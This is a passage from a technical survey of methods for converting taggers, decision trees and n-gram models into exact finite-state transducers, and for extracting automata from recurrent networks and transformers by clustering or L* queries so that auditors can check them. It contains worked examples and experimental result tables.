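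For the two-tag HMM above, with x and y as its only symbols, the machine gives multiple outputs for some strings however large the window is, although he expected these to disappear once the window was large enough. One example is a string (xy)ⁿx that is too long for any one window to reach both ends. Within each window, changing some of the tags from B to A gains at most a factor of two from the symbols and loses at least a factor of four from switching. The all-B and all-A taggings therefore both pass in every window, and the machine outputs both.

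Kempe's best result was for a reduced set of nine tags and 67 classes. With a look-back of three and a look-ahead of one, the transducer gave a single output for each of the 877 test sentences and agreed with the HMM on every tag. He did not report testing whether the transducer was single-valued on all inputs. If the 877 sentences were a random sample, up to 0.34% of sentences, or about one in 290, could still have a second output, at 95% confidence. The result is even weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

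His 18-tag machine with a window of (2,1) also agreed with the HMM on 100.00% of tags, but it was not equivalent to the HMM. It gave two outputs for one sentence in 877 (0.11%). The agreement figure did not reveal this because the output that the tagger happened to keep for that sentence was evidently the HMM's.

If the transducer fails the test, an auditor can repeat the test on a smaller set of inputs. For example, the auditor can compose the transducer with an automaton that accepts only strings with at most five ambiguous words in a row. If the result is single-valued, the transducer equals the HMM on every such string, and a simple program can check whether a given sentence meets the condition.

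### Rules, decision trees and n-grams

An exact conversion is always possible for trained models that do not have to compare whole paths. One is the tagger Eric Brill introduced in 1992, which first gives each word its most frequent tag and then applies a list of correction rules in order. A training program builds the list by repeatedly adding the rule that removes the most errors. One rule might change a past participle to a past tense after a proper noun, and a later one might change a past tense to a past participle before "by". In "a portrait of Anna painted by Ben", the first rule wrongly tags "painted" as a past tense, and the second changes it back.

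Roche and Schabes turned such a tagger into a sequential transducer. They wrote each rule as a small transducer, extended it to apply at every position in one pass, composed the resulting transducers in order, and made the result deterministic by delaying output where a tag depends on the next word. Each rule looks only a fixed distance ahead, and so does any finite list of rules, so the (xy)ⁿ problem does not arise.

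Roche and Schabes's proof has to deal with rules whose matches overlap. For example, a rule that changes aaa to bbb could turn daaaad into either dbbbad or dabbbd. They always take the leftmost match, as Brill's tagger does, and prove that every system of this kind then has an equivalent sequential transducer.

Training on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, produced 280 rules. The finite-state tagger gave the same output as the original and processed 10,800 words per second instead of 500. Looking up words took most of the remaining time. The part that applied the rules ran at 125,100 words per second, and its transducer occupied 440 kilobytes. An auditor could check that transducer, and the findings would apply directly to Brill's rules.

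Decision trees can also be compiled into transducers. Sproat and Riley did this in *Compilation of Weighted Finite-State Transducers from Decision Trees*, using trees that predict how speakers pronounce a phoneme in context. The tree for the vowel in "odd" first tests whether the vowel begins the word, then whether the next sound is an alveolar consonant, such as z. When both are true, the tree gives one pronunciation a probability of about 0.39, because 119 of the 308 training examples at that leaf had it.

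The conversion requires each leaf to specify how to rewrite one symbol and each question to be one that a finite automaton can evaluate on the input. Every leaf then becomes a weighted rewriting rule, and the intersection of all the rules is the transducer for the tree. Sproat and Riley converted 40 trees with 291 leaves, and the transducers gave the same pronunciations and weights as the original trees on 300 sentences, or about 10,500 phonemes. Exactness follows from the construction, so this comparison only checked that the program was correct, whereas Kempe's main evidence was his 877 sentences.

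The transducers were much larger than the trees. The tree for the phoneme t had 22 leaves and took up 2,990 bytes, but its transducer had 8,382 states and 1.5 million transitions. The intersection of all 40 transducers would have been too large to build in advance. The transducers carry weights that reproduce the trees' probabilities, so a program still has to compare paths to pick the best pronunciation of a whole sentence.

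An n-gram language model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so a weighted automaton can use those words as its state. Most word combinations never occur in the training text, and a back-off model stores probabilities only for those that do. For any other combination, it drops the earliest word of the history and multiplies the next word's probability under the shorter history by a penalty.

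If the move to a shorter history is an ordinary transition, the automaton can take it even for a word seen after the longer history, which can give the wrong probability. Suppose "cat" has probability 0.01 after "the" and 0.05 without any history, and the penalty for moving to the shorter history is a factor of 0.4. The correct probability is 0.01, but the path through the shorter history gives 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A program that takes the best path returns 0.02, and one that adds the paths returns 0.03. Allauzen, Mohri and Roark described two ways to avoid this in 2003. One uses a failure transition, which the automaton may take only when the current state has no transition for the next word. The other rearranges the states to remove the incorrect paths without failure transitions.

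### Neural networks

An exact automaton also exists for any recurrent network that runs on a real computer, provided the hardware always returns the same result for the same calculation. The network's hidden vector can take only finitely many values. Each value becomes a state, and the network's update rule gives the next state for each input token. The same reasoning applies to the HMM that compares counts. A program that stores the difference between x's and y's in a 64-bit counter can represent at most 2⁶⁴ differences, and it fails or gives wrong results once the difference no longer fits.

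With m numbers of b bits each, the automaton has up to 2ᵐᵇ states. Three 8-bit numbers give up to 16.8 million states, which existing verification programs can handle. Ten 8-bit numbers give up to about 10²⁴, and the earlier example of a hundred 32-bit numbers gives up to 2³²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁶³.

For a transformer, the argument relies on the limit on how much text it can take in at once, called its context. If the transformer always drops the oldest token when the context is full, its next prediction depends only on the tokens still there, so each possible context can be a state. In this respect, a transformer with a context of N tokens is an n-gram model with n = N + 1. A vocabulary of two tokens and a context of 20 give about 2.1 million states. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, and a vocabulary of 100,000 and a context of a million give about 10 to the power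 of five million.

If the context can be any length, whether an exact automaton exists depends on the type of attention and the precision of the arithmetic. Lin and Barcelo describe an idealised transformer in which each position attends only to the earlier position with the highest score, and information about word order comes only from masking. Such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which finite automata can also recognise, so each has an exact automaton for texts of any length. If attention instead averages over all positions with unlimited precision, a transformer can compare the number of x's with the number of y's, which no finite automaton can do for texts of every length. At fixed precision, rounding eventually erases a difference of one symbol, so the comparison fails on long enough texts.

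These state counts are upper limits. A recurrent network that had perfectly learned to recognise binary multiples of three might have 10⁹⁶³ possible hidden vectors, but an automaton with three states would classify every input the same way. The argument from precision does not help in finding those three states, because minimising the large automaton requires building it first. Checking a candidate automaton against the network is also hard in general.

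## Reading an automaton off a network's hidden states

To find a small automaton that behaves like a recurrent network, researchers run strings through the network, record the hidden vectors it reaches, and treat vectors that lie close together as one state. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes an early version of this method.

Their networks are second-order, meaning each input symbol has its own weight matrix. At each step, the network multiplies the hidden vector by the current symbol's matrix and maps every number in the result into the range from 0 to 1. It accepts a string if one designated number in the final hidden vector is above 0.5.

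The extraction algorithm divides the range of each of the N numbers in the hidden vector into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden vectors into qᴺ cells. The cell containing the network's initial vector becomes the start state. From each state, the algorithm tries every input symbol and records a transition to the cell containing the resulting vector. If that cell is new, the algorithm adds it as a state to search later. The search ends when every state has a transition for every symbol, and standard minimisation then merges states that behave alike. Eight neurons and three intervals give 6,561 cells, but the search usually visits only some of them.

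Two hidden vectors in the same cell may lead to different cells when the network reads the same symbol. Omlin and Giles follow only the first vector that reached the cell. Many later methods cluster a sample of hidden vectors instead of using a grid, and commonly resolve such conflicts by keeping the most frequent transition, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). Either rule produces a deterministic automaton by ignoring some of the network's behaviour.

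### A grid that is too coarse

Suppose a network with two neurons has learned to recognise binary multiples of three. It accepts when the first neuron is above 0.5, and its hidden vectors always stay within 0.05 of one of three points:

| Remainder so far | Hidden vector | Cell with two intervals | Cell with three intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | high, low | high, low |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | low, low | low, low |
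| 2 | (0.1, 0.4) | low, low | low, middle |

With two intervals per neuron, remainders 1 and 2 share a cell. The search first reaches that cell with the vector for remainder 1. From this vector, a 0 leads to remainder 2, which is in the same cell, and a 1 leads back to remainder 0. The extracted automaton therefore has two states and accepts any string with an even number of 1s. It accepts every multiple of three up to 18, but it also wrongly accepts 101 (5) and rejects 10101 (21).

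Keeping only the most frequent transition does not help. Reading a 1 moves the state out of the shared cell from remainder 1 but leaves it there from remainder 2. If the sample contains more cases of remainder 2 than of remainder 1, the automaton never leaves the shared state and accepts only strings without a 1. With three intervals, the two remainders fall in different cells, and the algorithm finds the correct automaton.

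Omlin and Giles try q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. In this example, including the string 101 in the training set would rule out the two-state machine.

### Better than the network, and so a poor stand-in

To test the method, Omlin and Giles generated a random automaton with ten states and trained networks on strings labelled by it. They trained 25 networks with eight neurons on each of five training sets. These are the average error rates of the networks and of the automata chosen by the rule above, for three of the sets:

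| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Automaton, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Automaton, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |

These errors are measured against the ten-state automaton, not the network. The first row is an excellent result for someone who wants to learn the grammar. For an auditor, however, each network error that the extracted automaton corrects is a mismatch between the two, as with Kempe's transducers. If the network errs on 4.59% of long strings and the extracted automaton on 0.02%, they must disagree on at least 4.57%.

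A more extreme case appears in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. One of their networks learned to reject strings containing 000. After 40 passes through the training data it classified all the short test strings correctly, but only about 1% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on about 99% of them. (The table with these figures labels them as errors, but the text treats them as accuracies.)

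### Kolen's objection

In automata theory, two input histories can reach the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby hidden vectors may lead to different outputs on some future input. In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that extraction can therefore produce illusory automata.

One of his examples is a system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A, B or C depending on whether the result is in the lower, middle or upper third of the range. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the outputs agree for seven steps. At the eighth, the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, so the outputs are C and A. Dividing the range into cells a thousand times smaller delays this disagreement by only about ten steps.

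Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave in the same way. He took a network with three units and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave a different output from the rest, and after 50 steps they had spread across the whole region the network can reach. An extracted automaton would appear nondeterministic, although the network is deterministic. On a real computer this network still has an exact automaton, but an extraction method could not find it by grouping nearby vectors.

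His second argument concerns the observer. A dot moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Across all speeds, the records form a language in which each run of r's precedes a run of l's of almost the same length. No finite automaton can recognise this language, but a machine with a stack can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, a machine with a stack can't recognise the resulting language either. The dot moves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the partition.

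Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who uses a network to design an automaton and then throws the network away. It does matter to an auditor, because the audited network stays in use.

### When networks settle into states

The objection does not apply if the network's updates pull nearby vectors together. Manolios and Fanelli observed this in networks without symbol-specific matrices in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994). With long enough training, some of these networks became true finite automata because their hidden vectors converged to stable regions.

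According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), Mike Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly recognises a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden vectors to match the states of an automaton for that language. "Robustly" means that small amounts of noise do not change the network's answers. The theorem therefore covers only networks that have already learned a regular language well, and an auditor usually does not know whether the network under examination is one of them.

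A third reason is saturation. A simple recurrent network computes its new hidden vector as tanh(Uh + Vx), where h is the old vector, x represents the current symbol, and U and V are weight matrices. Tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. As the weights grow, its outputs approach −1 or 1, so in the limit a hidden vector of d numbers has at most 2ᵈ possible values. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, summarise earlier work showing that simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) become finite automata in this limit. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) do not, because they can count.

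Training can also impose discrete states. Das and Mozer built a network that clusters its hidden vectors while it learns and treats each deviation from a cluster as noise. This answers Kolen's objection only for networks trained this way.

In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues addressed Kolen's objection by training second-order networks from ten random initial vectors for each task. They extracted automata using 3 to 15 clusters, and on average 75% were correct. The choice of initial vector made little difference when there were enough clusters. But each initial vector belonged to a separately trained network, so the experiment did not directly test whether nearby vectors in one network drift apart.

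### How much depends on the network

The standard test for extraction is a set of seven small languages of binary strings, proposed by Masaru Tomita in 1982. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used them to compare simple networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and multiplicative-integration networks, which approximate second-order ones. The study extracted 130 automata for each combination of network type and language, from networks that classified every training string correctly.

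All the designs yielded some correct automata for the easier languages. For the language of strings such as 101010, the automata from simple tanh networks were nearly 100% accurate on average, but only about 10% of them were exactly right. The fifth and sixth languages were the hardest. The fifth requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, and the sixth requires the difference between the two counts to be a multiple of three. In both, changing any one digit of an accepted string means it is no longer accepted. Only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks produced correct automata for them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other designs may store their states in ways that clustering by distance cannot separate.

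The network's design is only part of the explanation. Merrill and Tsilivis later extracted correct automata for both languages from simple networks with tanh, even with ordinary clustering. They had trained their networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, with a label for every prefix, whereas the 2018 networks were trained on strings of at most 12 symbols for these languages.

Their own method, state merging, starts with a tree that has one state for every prefix of a sample of strings. Each state is labelled with the network's answer and hidden vector for that prefix. The method merges two states if their answers match and the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance, so the number of states is not fixed in advance. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings outside the sample. With 300 strings of ten symbols and κ = 0.01, the method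 found the correct automaton for the first six languages in all five trials. For the seventh, it did so in three of the five trials, and its average accuracy was 99.62%, compared with 57.35% for clustering. The networks made no errors on held-out strings, so accuracy here also measures agreement with the network.

A tolerance that is too loose has the same effect as a coarse grid. For the language of strings such as ababab, κ = 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that merging is safe if √κ < √2(1/√d − ε), where ε is the largest distance between a hidden vector and its saturated version, after scaling. Their vectors have d = 100 entries, so with κ = 0.01, ε must be below about 0.029. Even then, the proof shows only that two merged vectors represent the same state of the saturated network, which may differ from the network in use.

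More training made extraction easier even after the networks had stopped making errors. For the sixth language, extraction required far fewer sample strings when the network had been trained for 20 passes through the data than when it had been trained for two.

### From hidden states to programs

An automaton with many states can be hard to understand even if it is correct. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further in *Opening the AI black box* and turned small recurrent networks into Python programs. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and looks for clusters of hidden vectors that represent bits or whole numbers. It then writes the network's update rule as a table and searches for a short formula that fits it.

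For binary addition, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program adds column by column in the usual way. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that it correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network does the same comes from tests.

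MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on some because noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted. It failed on others because the network used continuous quantities, as in finding the most common number in a list. MIPS also failed on some tasks that need only a small automaton. It solved running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

### Recent work

Researchers have since extended extraction beyond small artificial languages. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for very large or infinite alphabets. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts controllers from networks that choose actions from incomplete information, so that existing verification methods can check the controllers. These controllers match the network's decisions on sampled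 runs as closely as possible, but not necessarily exactly.

Ginn and colleagues extracted transducers from simple networks trained on real language data. Their algorithm splits a cluster when its vectors have conflicting next transitions. They adapted this idea from Gail Weiss and colleagues, who refine a partition while learning an automaton. The algorithm deletes conflicting transitions that occur less often than a set minimum, so rare behaviour can disappear at this step. Ginn and colleagues also penalised weights that magnify small differences between hidden vectors, the problem Kolen identified.

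The transducers inflected 38% to 99% of words correctly, depending on the language, with a median of about 80% across 22 languages. For converting spelling to pronunciation, the median was only 28%, partly because the networks read from left to right and had to choose a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before seeing the next letter. Delayed output or a second pass in the other direction could fix this, as in Kempe's taggers. These figures measure how often the transducers were correct, not how often they agreed with the networks. Ginn and colleagues also note that attempts to extract automata from transformers have had mixed success.

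Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) give the strongest guarantees so far in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small recurrent controllers, which move around a grid reading and writing symbols, to imitate programs for arithmetic. After seeing 25 examples of adding binary numbers of at most three digits, some controllers correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, which can take 50 million steps.

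Papazov and colleagues extract controllers by putting two hidden vectors in the same group if they lie within a distance ε of each other or are linked by a chain of vectors, each within ε of the next. Their method then merges groups to remove conflicting transitions. If merging leads to an inconsistency, the method halves ε and starts again. The AI model GPT-6 Astra then wrote proofs that the extracted controllers work for inputs of any length. Testing alone could not have shown this, because a controller can pass every test and still fail on longer inputs. As an example, Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that behaves correctly on all inputs up to the training length but stops too early on longer ones.

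To transfer the proofs to the networks, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no further run would change the extracted automaton. In one experiment it stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. For a second type of controller, whose hidden vector is a set of probabilities over states, they show that the network and the automaton always act alike if two conditions hold. The vector must stay within ε of certainty about the right state, and the correct action's score must exceed every other score by more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. Proving that a network meets these conditions would require a bound on its hidden vectors over runs of every length, and they have only tested the conditions on finite runs.

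## Learning an automaton by putting queries to the network

Grouping hidden vectors into states requires guessing how close two vectors must be to count as one state. Another approach infers the states from the network's answers to chosen strings. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language from two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string the automaton classifies wrongly.

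### L* on multiples of three

Suppose the unknown language is the set of binary numbers divisible by three, with the empty string counting as zero. L* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row represents a string, and each column represents a suffix that L* appends to it. Strings with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix gives them different answers.

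At first the table has one state, for the empty string, and one column, for the empty suffix. L* also queries the one-symbol extensions, 0 and 1. The empty string and 0 are in the language, but 1 is not, so L* adds a state for 1 and queries its extensions, 10 (two) and 11 (three). 10 is not in the language, so it matches the state for 1, and 11 is in the language, so it matches the state for the empty string. The table is now closed, meaning that every extension of a state has the same row as some state.

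L* can now propose a two-state automaton. Reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the automaton accepts every string with an even number of 1s. This is the same wrong automaton that the coarse grid produced in the earlier example.

The shortest counterexample is 101 (five), which this automaton accepts. L* adds 101 and its prefix 10 to the table. The strings 1 and 10 have had the same row so far, but appending a 1 turns them into 11, which is in the language, and 101, which is not. They therefore cannot share a state, and L* adds the suffix 1 as a second column. After a few more queries, the table contains three different rows:

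| Strings | In the language? | In the language with a 1 appended? |
|---|---|---|
| empty, 0, 11 | yes | no |
| 1, 100, 1010 | no | yes |
| 10, 101, 1011 | no | no |

Each distinct row is a state and corresponds to one remainder. The table also gives the transitions. For example, 100 has the same row as 1, so reading a 0 after 10 leads back to the state for 1. This second proposal is correct, and L* found it with 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

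If the language is regular and every answer is correct, L* finds the smallest automaton for it. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so learning an automaton with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a version that needs on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries, where k is the alphabet size and m is the length of the longest counterexample. Letting the learner choose the strings makes a large difference, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard.

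A neural network can answer a membership query by processing the string, but it cannot answer an equivalence query, which concerns infinitely many strings. Membership queries alone can never identify the network's language, since infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. The same difficulty arises when an auditor asks whether every string the network accepts satisfies some rule. This is a superset query, one of several other types that Angluin (1988) studied in *Queries and Concept Learning*.

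### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) replaces the equivalence query with a search that uses the network's hidden vectors. The program compares the automaton proposed by L* with a second automaton, which it builds by dividing the hidden vectors into cells and following one vector from each cell, as Omlin and Giles did. It starts with a single cell that covers all the hidden vectors.

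The program explores the two automata in step. If it reaches a string that the network accepts and L*'s automaton rejects, or the reverse, it returns that string to L* as a counterexample.

A less direct conflict arises when two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of L*'s automaton. That automaton has no redundant states, so it must accept some suffix from one of the two states and reject it from the other. The program appends this suffix to both strings and runs the results through the network. If either output differs from that of L*'s automaton, the program has found a counterexample. If both outputs match, the network classifies the two extended strings differently, so the original strings should not share a cell. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, splits the cell in two, and the search starts again. The search ends when the two automata match.

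Every counterexample is real, because the program has run it through the network. The program also separates two states only when it has found strings that show the network treating them differently. The final automaton can therefore have too few states, but never more than the smallest automaton that matches the network exactly. Clustering does not guarantee this, because a badly placed boundary between clusters can create meaningless states.

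### Why two matching automata can both be wrong

The earlier two-neuron network for multiples of three shows how the search can end too soon. Its hidden vectors lie near (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4) for remainders 0, 1 and 2. L* first proposes the automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The empty string and the string 1 lead to different states of this automaton, but their hidden vectors both lie in the single starting cell, and the network classifies the two strings differently. The program therefore separates (0.9, 0.1) from (0.1, 0.1).

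The vector for remainder 2 is closer to (0.1, 0.1), so it falls in the same cell as remainder 1. The automaton built from these two cells is now identical to L*'s proposal. The program finds no more conflicts and accepts the proposal without having tried any string longer than two symbols. Both automata accept 101, which the network rejects.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) describe two safeguards in an extended version with the same title. One is to make the first split of the hidden vectors along up to ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 cells. The other is to try 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting an automaton for a small artificial language. In the example, these strings would almost certainly expose the error, because the two-state automaton is wrong on about half of all long strings. Without the safeguards, the program usually accepted L*'s first proposal,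 and average agreement with the network fell from 88–100% to 54–75%.

The safeguards make an early stop less likely, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that they match the network. Both the search and the random sample can miss a difference that appears only on long or unusual strings.

### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on GRUs with 50 hidden units, one for each of the seven Tomita languages. It found the correct automaton in under a second each time.

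They then generated 30 random automata with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. For each, they trained six two-layer networks, three GRUs and three LSTMs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. Extraction had a limit of 30 seconds. These are average results for the ten-state automata, compared with k-means clustering of hidden vectors on the same networks. Agreement is measured on random strings of 100 symbols:

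| Network and hidden size | Test accuracy of network | States found with L* | Time with L* | Agreement with L* | Agreement with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 31 s | 88% | 65% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 21 s | 99% | 75% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 16 s | 100% | 89% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 29 s | 92% | 84% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 12 s | 100% | 99% |

Poorly trained networks yielded larger automata that matched them less closely, but a larger hidden vector did not make extraction harder. The grid method of Omlin and Giles did much worse on these networks. With only two intervals per dimension, it produced up to 100,000 states in 500 seconds. For the largest networks with ten-state targets, its automata still had no complete path for any random string of 50 symbols or more.

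More extraction time helps only a little when a network has learned badly. Some networks trained on automata with ten states and ten symbols were only 74% to 79% accurate. After 1,000 seconds, the automata extracted from these networks had 728 to 830 states and agreed with them on 81% to 90% of strings, about five percentage points more than after 50 seconds. Finding a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average, so most of the time went into filling the observation table. With k = 10 symbols and n = 800 states, kn² is 6.4 million queries.

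Large alphabets cause the same problem, because the table needs an extension for every pair of state and symbol. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 50,000 extensions per state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* learns from recorded runs of the network instead of queries, so it cannot choose strings to settle a doubtful case.

### Random strings and short mistakes

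Random sampling could replace the search through hidden states. It is simpler and needs no access to the network's internals. L* with up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query also found the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages, taking about ten seconds per language.

Random sampling did much worse on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language and gave each method 400 seconds. Searching the hidden states produced automata that handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training strings. The automata from random sampling handled a depth of two for the GRU and three for the LSTM, with 87.12% and 94.19% agreement.

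The difference arises because random strings rarely contain nested brackets. The string (()) is one of 614,656 four-symbol strings over this alphabet. The search through hidden states found it in less than two seconds for each network, while random sampling took 32.6 seconds to find a string with nested brackets for the GRU and 57.5 seconds for the LSTM. The next counterexample from random sampling for the LSTM took 231.5 seconds.

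The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the LSTM also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

A counterexample can be a mistake by either the network or the automaton. Of the seven that the search found for the email LSTM, three were the network's mistakes, and in the other four L*'s automaton accepted a string that the network had correctly rejected. Someone who knows the intended rule has to tell the two kinds apart.

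The method did not produce a usable substitute for this LSTM. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. The run would still have been useful to an auditor, because the three wrongly accepted strings are proven faults in the network, however inaccurate the automaton is.

### Extraction from transformers

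Transformers have no running state, so it is less clear what to divide into cells. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applied Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network.

Their transformers were BERT-type models, which read a whole string at once and classify it from a single final vector. The imitator was trained to give the same answers as the transformer and to produce a hidden vector at the end of each string that was close to the transformer's final vector. It also used a copy of the transformer's last layer, which turns the final vector into an answer.

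For eight of the 16 languages tested, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every string. These are some of the results:

| Language | Transformer correct | Imitator agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings without 000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 95.57% | 95.57% | 95.36% |
| Even numbers of 0s and 1s | 53.13% | 77.91% | 75.69% |
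| Binary multiples of three | 47.83% | 65.34% | 69.11% |
| Parity | 50.13% | 49.94% | 99.63% |

Removing the goal of matching the final vectors lowered agreement to 89.65% for brackets nested up to four deep, and from 76.03% to 51.04% for the sixth Tomita language.

The high agreement on parity does not show that the method worked as intended. The figures imply that the automaton disagreed with the imitator on about half the strings, even though it came from the imitator. The transformer may have given almost every string the same answer, and L* may have stopped at an automaton that did the same.

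The automata for hard languages had about 30 states, although a correct one needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transformers had memorised common patterns instead of learning the rule. They may be right, but some of the extra states could come from the imitator's mistakes, since for multiples of three it differed from the transformer on more than a third of the strings.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object to the imitator for a similar reason. The extracted automaton reflects the imitator's hidden states, which need not correspond to anything in the transformer. The objection also applies to the counterexamples, which are genuine only for the imitator. An auditor could check each counterexample by running it through the transformer, but would need to check the entries in the observation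 table the same way.

They argue that the imitator is also unnecessary, because a transformer that has learned a regular language must compute the information in the automaton's state, even if it recomputes it from the whole string each time. They therefore put L*'s queries directly to the transformer and divide its final vectors, taken just before the output layer, into cells. To follow a transition, the program appends a symbol and runs the transformer on the whole string again. This produces a Moore machine, a finite automaton in which each state carries an output label. The labels can take more than two values, so the method also covers transformers trained to predict which symbols can come next.

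Their transformers had one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, and were trained on 10,000 binary strings of 32 symbols to predict the state of the correct automaton after each symbol. Across seven languages with three training runs each, the method found the correct automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, taking at most 0.3 seconds, and reached the 30-second limit in the other two.

However, an automaton that is correct for the task is not always a good model of the network. For parity, the method found the correct automaton in two of the three runs, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. At the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time. The search had covered only short strings, on which the transformers were still right.

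The opposite happened when the transformers were trained only on strings that belonged to the language. Those trained on strings made up entirely of 1s never learned the correct output after a 0, and were wrong at all of the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted automata agreed with them completely and so reproduced the error, because they lacked the rejecting state that a 0 should lead to. The method was less successful on brackets nested up to two deep, where all three runs timed out and agreement was 62.1%.

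Both studies used small artificial languages, and neither method has been shown to work on a language model as large as a chatbot's. Direct queries are safer for an audit because they remove one source of mismatch, but they don't make the equivalence query any easier.

### When no finite automaton is enough

L*'s guarantee requires a regular language, and balanced brackets of unlimited depth are not regular. With one type of bracket, an automaton needs another state for every extra level of nesting. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, most counterexamples were strings nested one level deeper than before, and each new automaton was correct to a slightly greater depth. This process would continue indefinitely unless the network stopped following the rule. For the GRU, the search eventually found a deeply nested, unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next automaton was more complicated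 and no longer matched balanced brackets up to any fixed depth.

Weiss and colleagues saw the same growth in networks trained as language models. These networks do not accept or reject strings, so the researchers set a probability threshold and counted a string as accepted if every symbol, including the end-of-string symbol, had at least that probability given the symbols before it. The language therefore depends on the threshold, and any string containing a less probable symbol is excluded before extraction begins.

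For the language of n a's followed by n b's, they used a threshold of 0.1 and obtained automata that were correct up to n = 20. By then, L* took about a minute to produce each proposal, and the extraction stopped at the 400-second limit.

The number of states grows much faster with several types of bracket, because the automaton has to remember which brackets are open and in what order. With three types, it needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 states to handle every nesting up to a depth of three, and 9,841 states for a depth of eight, not counting a rejecting state. When L* was run on a GRU language model trained on this language with a few extra letters, it produced a 26-state automaton after 128 seconds, which handled many but not all nestings up to a depth of three. The next automaton had 47 states and revealed that the GRU accepted a string in which an outer square bracket closed before the round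 bracket inside it.

Counterexamples sampled from the language model were less useful. The first had 57 symbols, and L* could not finish processing it within the time limit. With samples of at most ten symbols, L* proposed 23 automata, but the last accepted a string of four unmatched closing brackets, which the network rejects.

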